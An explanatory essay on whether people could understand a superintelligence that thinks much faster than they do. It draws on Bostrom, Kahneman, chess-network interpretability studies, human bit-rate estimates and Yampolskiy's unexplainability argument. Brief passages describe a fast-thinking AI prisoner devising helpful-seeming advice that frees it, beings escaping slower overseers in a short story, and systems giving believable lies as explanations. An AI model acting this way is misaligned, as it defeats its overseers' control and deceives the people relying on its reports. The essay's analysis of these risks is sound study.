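# Could people understand a superintelligence that thinks much faster than they do, and would it tolerate their limits?

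## What would it mean to understand a mind that thinks much faster?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms the best humans in almost every domain of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in roughly this sense in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and most people who use it now mean a machine. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it only plays chess. In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom included general wisdom and social skills among the areas where such a mind would surpass people. Social skills can be used to cheat people, so the definition leaves open how a superintelligence would treat anyone.

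In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He wrote that it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that such machines would end the human era and advance technology faster than people could comprehend.

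Good assumes in his proviso that people could follow what the machine told them, and that it would take the trouble to tell them. It is an open question whether people could understand a mind far faster than their own and far wider in its associations, and whether that mind would tolerate them. Tolerance here means patience with slowness, allowance for error, and a willingness to leave people room when doing so has drawbacks.

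### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves with more of them or better organisation. A quality superintelligence is better at thinking than people, and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares its lead over people to people's lead over other animals.

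*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the ways of being more intelligent with the ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. It also considers the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. It is unclear what ten times the quality would mean, since a mind can improve in many respects.

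Whether people could understand such a mind depends a good deal on its form. A speed superintelligence, in the strict sense, has only thoughts that a person could also have had, given enough lifetimes. Its notes would be too long for any one person to read, but no part of them would be beyond human understanding. A quality superintelligence might have thoughts that no person could have. Vinge's image of a dog's mind that runs at very high speed but remains a dog's mind suggests how little speed alone might add. The forms may not stay separate for long. Bostrom argues that each could eventually give rise to the others, as when a fast mind spends its extra time designing a better one.

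The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) doubted that speed has much to do with intelligence. He argued that recognising a pattern takes a large memory and a reliable way of finding the right item in it, while anyone can always get speed by running enough processors in parallel. His argument is a good reason to doubt that fast hardware would make a dull program clever. It has less force against Bostrom's definition, which starts with a mind as able as a human one and speeds it up.

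### Fast and slow thinking

People also think at more than one speed. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2011) shows readers a photograph of a woman's face. They know she is angry as quickly as they know her hair is dark. Recognising a friend in a crowd works the same way, and hardly anyone could list the steps involved.

According to LitCharts' study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman's readers find that multiplying 17 by 24 requires them to go through a sequence of steps while holding information in their heads. One way is to calculate 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, and add the two to get 408, which means remembering the 340 while working out the 68.

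The face triggers fast associative thinking, in which one idea or pattern automatically brings up another, without steps that the thinker can report. The multiplication requires slow deliberate thinking, which proceeds by effortful steps that the thinker holds in working memory (the small store of things a person can keep in mind while using them) and can largely report afterwards. Kahneman calls these System 1 and System 2, labels he took from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. Practice can shift a task from slow to fast thinking. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* lists among its automatic acts answering 2 + 2, driving on an empty road and, for a chess master, finding a strong move.

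Fast thinking is hard for an observer to follow. If a superintelligence worked mostly by association, over far more material than any person could read, then asking for its steps might be like asking someone how they knew that the woman was angry. The person would probably give an answer, and psychologists have tested how reliable such answers are.

Do today's machines have anything that corresponds to the two kinds of thinking? The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Training sets the parameters, which are the numerical settings of those calculations, so programmers don't write them by hand. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, in a fixed number of steps. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, produces a small piece of text with each forward pass, adds that piece to its input,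 and runs again. Many language models write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

The forward pass is somewhat like association, and the chain of thought is somewhat like deliberation. A chain of thought, like multiplication on paper, keeps intermediate results where the next step can use them and other people can read them.

Chess shows a limit to comparing a fast machine's thinking with a human expert's intuition. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible continuations. The study uses only the network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It makes one forward pass for each position and writes out no intermediate steps, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.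 From the outside, its play looks like that of a master who sees a good move at a glance.

The researchers found signs of calculation inside the network. A simple statistical tool could identify the move that the player would want to make after the opponent's reply from the network's internal activity, with 92% accuracy. The researchers had selected hard puzzles that the network solves and that have a single best line, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. But a single fast pass through the network can evidently contain something like wordless deliberation.

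### Four levels of understanding

"Understanding" a mind can mean knowing its goals, checking its results, following its reasons, or tracing the mechanism that produced them. People can do some of these without the others, as a single chess puzzle can show.

The puzzle comes from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, in which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran it through the same Leela network. White moves the queen to e8, on Black's back row, and gives check. Black takes the queen, and a white rook takes back on e8, giving checkmate. Suppose the engine plays this in front of spectators who know little more than the rules.

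People can know what a stronger chess player is aiming at, because the rules define winning, and this helps them predict the outcome even when they can't predict the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their levels apart, so he would make the same guess at the next move whichever of them was playing, but he would still expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict where they will end up without knowing which way the car will turn next.

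*Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on the same idea, restates it in terms of probabilities, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. A spectator with no idea what Deep Blue will play might give each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance. A hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. Her forecasts of each move are the same for both players, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Her confidence about the result must therefore come from knowing that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to wins, rather than from her forecasts of the moves.

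The same knowledge changes how she should interpret a surprising move. If Deep Blue gives away its queen, she has probably missed something, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is a blunder produced by chance.

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that programmers who write a superhuman chess engine therefore give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

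One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that there is nothing strange about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, anyone can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The reply is fair, but it also shows how limited this kind of understanding is. It requires knowing what a system aims for and that it can get there, but not how it works. In chess, the rules define the aim, and past results are evidence of a player's ability. No such rules define what a superintelligence would want, so people might lack even this limited understanding of it.

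In the queen-sacrifice puzzle, the spectators can easily check the result for themselves by replaying three moves and seeing that the king is in checkmate. Checking can also show that a machine is wrong. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a line from Stockfish, a leading engine, that turned out to be a draw when inspected move by move, because the extra material never led to a win. How hard a line is to check depends on its length and on whether it ends in something as plain as checkmate. If a queen were given up for slight pressure that mattered only forty moves later, the spectators would have much more to check and no obvious place to stop.

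It is harder to understand why the network gave up its queen, and why on e8. A strong player might explain that Black's king cannot escape its back row, and that the sacrifice draws a defender onto the one square where the rook can capture it with checkmate. A beginner could follow this, though she might never have found it herself. But this is the commentator's justification for the move, and it may or may not match anything that happened in the network. When a sacrifice leads to a less clear result, there may be no such explanation to give.

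The moves on the board don't show how the network chose them, so someone has to trace the mechanism. Sandmann and colleagues began to do this by stopping the network's calculation after each layer and converting the result so far into move probabilities. After the earliest layer, the winning queen sacrifice had a probability of 0.1%. From layer 4 through layer 12, the network favoured a pawn capture that gives check but doesn't lead to mate, and the probability of that capture reached 43.5%. The sacrifice overtook it only at layer 13, by 22.3% to 20.0%, and rose to 58.9% in the final output.

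These numbers record how the preference changed, but not why. Jenner and colleagues had looked for causes in a large set of puzzles by overwriting the network's activity on one square of the board at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. Overwriting the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually damaging. At layer 10, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. So the network was using information about a later move to choose the first one.

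Even a correct finding of this kind can mislead someone trying to predict what the machine will do. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network had the solution at some intermediate layer and lost it by the end. Of these, 87.3% involved a sacrifice. The look-ahead was working normally, but the late layers favoured safe play over the winning move. When the researchers weakened that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. An investigator who had traced only the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the winning move in all 8,648 puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot describe precisely how the network implements its preference for safety. The network is only about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

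## How large could the speed gap be, and what would it do to communication?

Researchers could take their time studying Leela's network because nobody was waiting for its next move. A machine at work would keep producing new thoughts while people studied its earlier ones, so the faster it ran, the further behind they would fall.

### Faster parts and faster thought

Estimates of the speed gap usually start by comparing the components of brains and computers. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares a neuron, which fires at most about 200 times a second, with a processor whose clock ticks about 2 billion times a second, or ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at about the speed of light, some 2.5 million times faster.

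Neither ratio estimates how much faster a machine would think, because a single clock tick or nerve impulse is not a thought. The brain has around a hundred billion neurons working at once, and nobody knows how many operations a chip would need to do what they do. Language models produce text much more slowly than clock speeds might suggest. They write in tokens, pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and in 2025 a typical commercial model produced very roughly 100 a second. Each token therefore took about a hundredth of a second, enough time for Bostrom's processor clock to tick 20 million times. The model spent that time on arithmetic with billions of parameters and on fetching them from memory.

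Brains have a similar gap between the part and the whole. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about as much, even though it fires only a few times a second.

### Ten bits a second

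Their simplest case is a typist. An expert copies 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister illustrates the figure another way. The typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking out one of them takes about ten yes-or-no answers.

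The typist may be limited by their fingers. To check this, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, because they study the cube before they start turning it, which separates taking in information from moving the hands. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means acquiring about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. The competition records for memorising binary digits and the order of a pack of cards work out at about 5 and 18 bits a second, respectively.

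The senses take in roughly a hundred million times as much information as a person acts on. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and each eye has 6 million of them, so each eye takes in over a billion bits a second.

The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's own table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and speech at 39. Angle puts the limit at under 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for a company that develops brain implants. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* they estimated people's capacity to select and prioritise information at only 3 to 4 bits a second.

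The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a more basic objection, telling The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a far higher rate. He later co-wrote a reply, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025). But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which are what matter when someone reads a machine's explanation or decides how to answer it.

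A conversation can have substance even at a low rate. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when both speakers share a language, a history and a situation, because it only has to refer to what the listener already knows. A fast machine that knew a person well could use the same shortcut, but this would help much less with anything new to the person.

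Elon Musk has argued for brain implants on the grounds that fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can handle. Jiang leaves open whether the brain contains a faster inner stream of plans, since nobody has measured it. But Jiang adds that a person would still have to recognise and confirm each decoded thought as something they meant to say. People also can't make up the difference by thinking several thoughts at once. Even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one at a time, and Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why.

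### A ten-second pause

Suppose a person takes ten seconds to answer a question. A mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human one would have about 2.8 hours of thinking time before the answer came. If the person waited until after a night's sleep to answer, the mind would have most of a year.

| Speed relative to a person | Thinking time during a ten-second reply | Thinking time during an eight-hour night |
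|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.8 hours | 333 days |
| 10,000 times | 28 hours | 9 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 116 days | 913 years |

The gap with language models is much smaller, at least when they are writing. At 100 tokens a second, a model produces about 4,500 words a minute, about 28 times the 160 words a minute that Zheng and Meister cite as a comfortable rate for a spoken presentation. At that ratio, a model could write in a ten-second pause what a person would take less than five minutes to say. Chatbots also do nothing between messages, so they lose no thinking time during a long pause, but that doesn't settle whether a mind that ran continuously would become impatient.

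Bostrom uses the larger ratios in several thought experiments about an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Even at 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to the emulation to take hours to fall, and Bostrom expects that such a mind would prefer to work with digital objects.

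Andrew Critch, in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, suggests showing people slowed-down footage of other people so that they can see how they might look to a much faster machine. A contributor to *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI*, a forum thread that links to Critch's post, assumes a machine ten million times as fast as a human, which would experience ten million years for each year of human history. But this is Bostrom's ratio for hardware, and there is no good reason to think that it also applies to thought. The footage is also misleading because it suggests a mind much like the viewer's that reaches the same thoughts sooner, whereas a machine might sort the world into quite different concepts.

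Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008) makes humans the fast thinkers. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and people have about ten years to study each part of the message before the next arrives. They work out that their world is a simulation run by much slower beings, learn how those beings communicate, and escape their control before the beings notice. The plot depends on people inferring an enormous amount from very little data, and it is debatable how far extra thinking time can replace data. One reader of *That alien message the animation*, a forum page about a film of the story, agreed that it was a poor analogy for AI risk but thought it gave a reasonable sense of why very superhuman systems with the wrong goals would be dangerous.

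If the slow beings were about as intelligent as the people in the story and had a transcript, they could follow every step of the escape plan, but they would finish reading it much too late.

### Too much to read

A reader can spend a week on a proof that someone else wrote in an hour. The lasting obstacle is the amount of material to read, leaving aside whether enough speed could produce new kinds of thought.

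Suppose a mind runs 1,000 times as fast as a person and records one hour of its thinking in about as much detail as a person talking aloud. At human speed, the recording would take 1,000 hours to play back, or 125 eight-hour working days. Over those 125 days the mind would run for another 3,000 hours, leaving the listener with 3 million more hours of playback.

Software companies already have a mild version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally read before anyone merges them into the shared code. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April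 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

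Human reviewers couldn't keep up the same level of care. The share of pull requests that received human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. If the figures for volume and review cover the same months, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human reviewer.

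The company's engineers could presumably understand these changes, but there were too many of them, and a doubling of the load was enough to cause the problem. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, which also suggests that the problem was volume rather than AI authorship.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. A small number of very prolific contributors probably produced most of the gap. Review may be even rarer in open-source projects. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people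 made with AI help received no review or comment from anyone else.

The company that He and colleagues studied showed no clear drop in code quality when human review decreased. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers caution that these measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. They also studied only one company, which did not limit its spending on AI tools. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, which none of the measures captures, so the company could have good software that fewer and fewer of its engineers understand.

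### What would slow it down

A fast mind would often have to wait for the rest of the world. One reader of Critch's post objected that processing information ten million times faster need not make a superintelligence ten million times more capable, because it might have to act through physical processes that take as long for it as for anyone else. Cell cultures would grow at the same rate for a machine biologist as for a human one, and people would take just as long to answer its messages.

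Computer scientists have a formula for this kind of limit, called Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project, and a machine thinks *s* times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project requires 90 days of thinking at human speed and 10 days of laboratory work. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about two hours, but the project would still take just over ten days. Making the machine another thousand times faster would save only about two more hours.

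The limit matters much less in mathematics and programming, which may need little or no laboratory work. It also does little to help people understand the machine. They would have ten days to study its plans, but it could make more plans during that time.

People could also slow a system down while trying to keep the quality of its thinking the same, so that weaker supervisors can follow its work as it happens. A person who reads 250 words a minute could keep up with one of the language models described above if its operators slowed it down about eighteen-fold. According to Zheng and Meister, tournaments in the real-time strategy game StarCraft already limit programs that play against people to a rate of actions that people can sustain.

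A small experiment with StarCraft II gives some idea of how much slowness hurts performance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chatbot model, played from text descriptions of the game against the weakest built-in opponent. It normally took about 6 seconds to answer, and the experimenter added further delays. The model won all ten games with no added delay, nine with 12 extra seconds, two with 25, and none with 31. Its decisions remained sensible but came too late to matter. The experiment had only ten games per setting, and it didn't test whether slowness makes supervision easier, because no one was trying to supervise the model.

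Running a system slowly reduces its daily output but doesn't change the content of its thoughts, so it would help people much more with a speed superintelligence than with a quality superintelligence. Operators would also have to keep their system slow while competitors ran theirs at full speed. The software company was under much milder pressure, yet when its human reviewers became the bottleneck, it began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval instead.

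## Could such a mind have thoughts that no person could ever grasp?

Slowing a machine down gives people more time to read its thoughts, but that won't help them understand concepts that a human brain can't form, which a quality superintelligence might use. Philosophers were arguing about limits of this kind long before language models existed, often by looking at animals.

### What a fast dog would miss

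Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls a speed superintelligence "weakly superhuman". Even this might be hard to contain, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would have years to come up with helpful-sounding advice that would also set him free. But Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. He asked whether a sped-up dog would produce even one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He evidently thought it would not, unless someone rewired the dog's mind first.

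A dog presumably wouldn't understand a railway timetable even after a thousand years with it, but this doesn't establish that people are in the same position relative to a superintelligence. Dogs have no language in which to describe what they are missing, and perhaps a species that has language faces no further barrier of this kind.

*Superintelligence 5* notes that, besides his comparison with animals, Bostrom illustrates quality superintelligence by comparing people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. People with face blindness, for example, can see perfectly well but have trouble recognising faces. They can often work out who a friend is from her hair, voice and walk, but they have to infer what other people simply see. Other people can tell them what they are missing, but if the whole species lacked some ability, there would be nobody to point it out.

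The philosopher Colin McGinn called this sort of limit cognitive closure in his paper "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn's example is a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think about atoms, however long it lived, even though it was made of them. He argued that people are similarly closed to the explanation of consciousness. They can learn about their experiences by looking inward and about neurons by examining brains, but he thought neither method could give them the concept that would connect the two.

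The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. A rat can learn its way through a complicated maze, but not one where the correct turn is right at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and left at the rest. Chomsky expected people to have such limits too, because he thought a mind's strengths and limits have the same source. Children learn a language from patchy evidence because they come prepared for languages of a certain kind, and a mind prepared for some kinds of theory will be poorly prepared for others.

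Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that animals understand neither the questions nor the answers, whereas people can at least ask how a brain produces consciousness. That difference gives people somewhere to start. Still, people who can ask a question may not be able to follow the answer, and the hardest cases may be questions that nobody has thought to ask.

### Humans who work for ants

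The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, works out what such a barrier would mean in practice. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans want what ants want, and he looks for a version of this arrangement that goes well for the ants. He tells the story in seven short memoirs by the humans.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, tasks that ants can appreciate. Then a disease arrives. The humans have never studied anything outside their work, so they keep building bridges while the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them in enormous farms, release them next to colonies and spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because ants cannot think about anteater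 farms.

The later memoirs add safeguards, and each one rules out something the ants badly need. If humans may only give information, they can tell ants where the food is but can't explain infection to them. If humans may act only in ways ants can recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. If humans may do anything except alter the anthills, they fill other planets, which the ants have no concept of, with laboratories devoted to protecting ants.

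In the last memoir, a council tries to determine what ants would want if they knew everything that humans know. It decides that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, though this is controversial. The council's question may not have an answer, since an ant that knew so much would no longer be much like an ant.

Ants can't understand what humans are aiming at, because most of what humans can do doesn't fit any concept an ant has. If a superintelligence could do things that far outside human ideas, people would have trouble giving it sensible instructions, even if it wanted to obey.

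Conitzer considers whether people might not be so far below a superintelligence, but doubts it. In that case, the machine might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person can understand one after a lifetime of study, and people could still contribute usefully to decisions, with effort and help. Conitzer argues that humans appeared only recently, so it would be a coincidence if they were already close to the limit, and that physicists still have little intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics a century after it was developed.

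Quantum mechanics is a less discouraging example than it sounds. Physicists can't easily picture what an electron is doing, but they can calculate what it will do very precisely, and engineers use the theory to design lasers. Mathematics lets people reason about things well beyond what they can imagine, and ants have no comparable tool.

### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that a person can come to understand anything that can be explained. He compares this ability to that of a general-purpose computer. An old computer is slower than a new one and has less memory, but it could run all the same programs given enough time and storage. Deutsch argues that an AI could likewise surpass people only in speed and memory, and that people can use computers of their own to make up the difference. He thinks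 that believing in parts of nature that people could never explain is much like believing in magic.

In 1936 Alan Turing described a very simple machine that can carry out any calculation a person could do by following rules with pencil and paper. A person can also follow the machine's rules by hand. So if a superintelligence is a program running on a computer, a person with enough paper and time could work through every step of any thought it had.

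There is also some historical evidence for Deutsch's view. Nobody in 1500 could have designed a nuclear reactor, but human brains have hardly changed since then, and many people whose great-grandparents couldn't read now study physics. Five centuries of discoveries seem to have produced nothing that a brain from 1500 couldn't have learned with good teaching. (The teaching wouldn't have helped a Tudor army win a battle against a modern one, so a machine could still defeat people with inventions they were perfectly able to understand.)

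Many ideas that seem too big for a human mind become manageable once someone finds a way to package them. Working memory holds only a few items, but an item can be large. The number 149217761945 is hard to remember as twelve digits but easy as the years 1492, 1776 and 1945. Mathematicians do something similar when they define a new term and then use it without thinking through the definition each time. Nobody has shown that every idea can be broken up and repackaged like this, but if every idea can, then a small working memory makes learning slower without putting anything permanently out of reach.

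No one has given an example of an idea that no human could grasp. That is weak evidence for Deutsch's view, because no one could give such an example even if such ideas existed. Conitzer uses the example of ants because a human author can't describe an option that no human could think of.

The argument from computers also seems to prove too much, since an ant's nervous system may well contain enough parts to make a general-purpose computer, but nobody can teach an ant to work as one. Deutsch's supporters can answer that the ant lacks the right software, since it can't learn and follow arbitrary rules, and people can. But people vary a great deal in what they can learn, and some master quantum mechanics in a few years while others never would, even with unlimited patience and good teachers. If being a universal explainer is all or nothing, it should begin at some point in the human range,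 and it is hard to say where. If it is a matter of degree, a machine could have much more of this ability than the best physicist.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that people are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since they got there first and nothing had adapted them to it especially well. That would leave plenty of room for intelligence above the human level. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence is not already at the human level, or only a little beyond it. Bostrom's argument is stronger, because a first attempt is seldom the best one possible. But even if far better minds can exist, people might still be able to learn what those minds discover, just as students can learn calculus without being able to invent it.

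### Following the steps

A more serious problem for the argument from computers is that people can carry out the steps of a thought without understanding it. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them.

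Searle was trying to show that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program. Many philosophers disagree, and some reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. But they and Searle agree that the man himself does not. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program on paper would likewise carry out the steps without understanding its thoughts.

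Deutsch's argument also relies on his view that people can create explanations, not just follow rules. But Turing's result is about which calculations a person or a machine can carry out. It doesn't show that people can understand all of those calculations, so Deutsch needs another argument for that.

Doing the steps by hand would also take far too long. A single forward pass of the Leela chess network uses nearly all of its 109 million parameters at least once. A person who did one multiplication every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need over a century to reproduce one forward pass on a single position, and would then know which move the network rated highest but not why.

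Kelly argues in The Technium that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which none of them has. When time is limited, a machine made of very different materials will be good at different things. Kelly therefore doubts that anyone will build a human-like mind on a silicon chip, and he expects large AI systems that run on chips to have minds unlike ours. His argument also weakens the claim that people could follow a machine's thoughts by simulating them.

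Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It is largely about the difference between what is possible in principle and what is possible in practice. Suppose a planner must choose which projects to fund, each project's value depends on which others go ahead, and the only way to find the best plan is to try every combination. With 10 projects there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, but with 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

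Growth like this would limit a superintelligence too. A machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more projects in the same time, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. To do much better, it would need a shortcut, and one mind can often explain a shortcut to another.

Many other tasks take a long time without growing so explosively, and on those a fast machine would keep its full advantage over people. Even when people have time to follow every step, they may miss the main idea. With some machine-made proofs, they can check every line and still not see why the theorem is true.

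People can divide up long tasks, which is how they build working airliners even though no one engineer understands every part. But this is less useful if the point of an idea lies in how its parts fit together. A machine that knew chemistry, contract law and advertising as well as the specialists do might form a plan that made sense only to someone who knew all three. A chemist, a lawyer and an advertiser could each confirm their own part of the plan and still miss its purpose. They might work it out if they talked for long enough, which seems quite feasible with three subjects but not with three hundred.

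### A loan decision with a hundred reasons

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to prove that some machine decisions are beyond human understanding. His unexplainability claim is that certain decisions of an intelligent system have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His incomprehensibility claim is that, for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any explanation that is 100% accurate.

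He begins the first argument with a mortgage lender that uses a neural network to approve or refuse applications, based on a hundred features of each applicant. The lender could give an applicant all hundred features and all the network's weights, which would be accurate but useless to her. Or it could name the one or two most important features. She would understand that explanation, but it would be inaccurate, because the other features also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

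Yampolskiy then generalises the example by treating explanation as a kind of compression. Every decision follows from the system's model and its input data, which one could write out together as one long number. A useful explanation has to be shorter than this number but keep all the information relevant to the decision. Shortening a file without losing information is called lossless compression, and there is a simple proof that no method can do it for every file.

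The proof works by counting. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: four with two digits, two with one digit, and the empty string. Any method that gave all eight a shorter code would have to use the same code twice, and a reader who received that code couldn't tell which string it stood for. The same holds for any length *N*, because there are 2ᴺ strings of that length and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten or more digits.

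Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions can't be explained in less than the full record without leaving something out. A system could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one, which he thinks could also be unsafe.

The counting is correct, but it applies to all possible strings, and nearly all of those are as patternless as a series of coin tosses. A lender's network is useful only because repayment follows patterns, so its decisions are not a random sample of strings. The proof doesn't show that any particular decision people care about can't be shortened. It also doesn't show that a shortened record would be short enough to read. A network of a trillion numbers compressed to a billion would still be too long for anyone to read.

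If a decision has no shorter explanation, the machine doesn't have one either. There is no insight that people are failing to grasp, just as there is probably no deep reason for the billionth digit of pi apart from the calculation that produces it. Yampolskiy accepts something close to this when he writes that another AI would face the same problem with the explanation, and that a system may not understand how it makes its own decisions. He compares such systems to people, who can't explain how they recognise a face. So the compression argument is about decisions that no mind can summarise without loss, and it doesn't show a difference between human minds and superior ones.

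### Enough of an explanation

Most people who ask for an explanation don't need a lossless one. Suppose the lender's system adds up points, and an applicant loses so many for her debts and missed payments that she would have failed even with the best possible values for the other 98 features. An explanation that mentions only her debts and missed payments is then an entirely accurate account of why she was bound to fail, though it leaves out how the system arrived at her exact score. In a closer case, where the other features could have changed the result, the same explanation would mislead her.

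Features interact in a neural network, so it is harder to establish that two of them are enough. But the lender can still change an input and run the network again. If the network would have approved the loan with the applicant's debts a third lower, she learns something true that she can act on. To find out whether the system treats older applicants worse, an inspector needs to run many applications with only the ages changed. Neither the applicant nor the inspector learns how the network works. An engineer would need to know much more to predict how it would treat an unfamiliar kind of applicant.

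Yampolskiy's first argument therefore rules out a short, complete explanation for every decision, but it allows partial explanations that are good enough for a purpose. A partial explanation is good enough only if the missing part doesn't matter and someone can tell that it doesn't. A mortgage lender can check by running its network a thousand times with different inputs, but people can't test a superintelligence's plan for reorganising the economy that way. If they want to know whether the plan contains anything harmful, they may most need the part that the summary leaves out.

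Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced system could give people believable lies as explanations, tailored to what they know and how they think. This is a problem of honesty, and it could arise even with decisions that are easy to explain.

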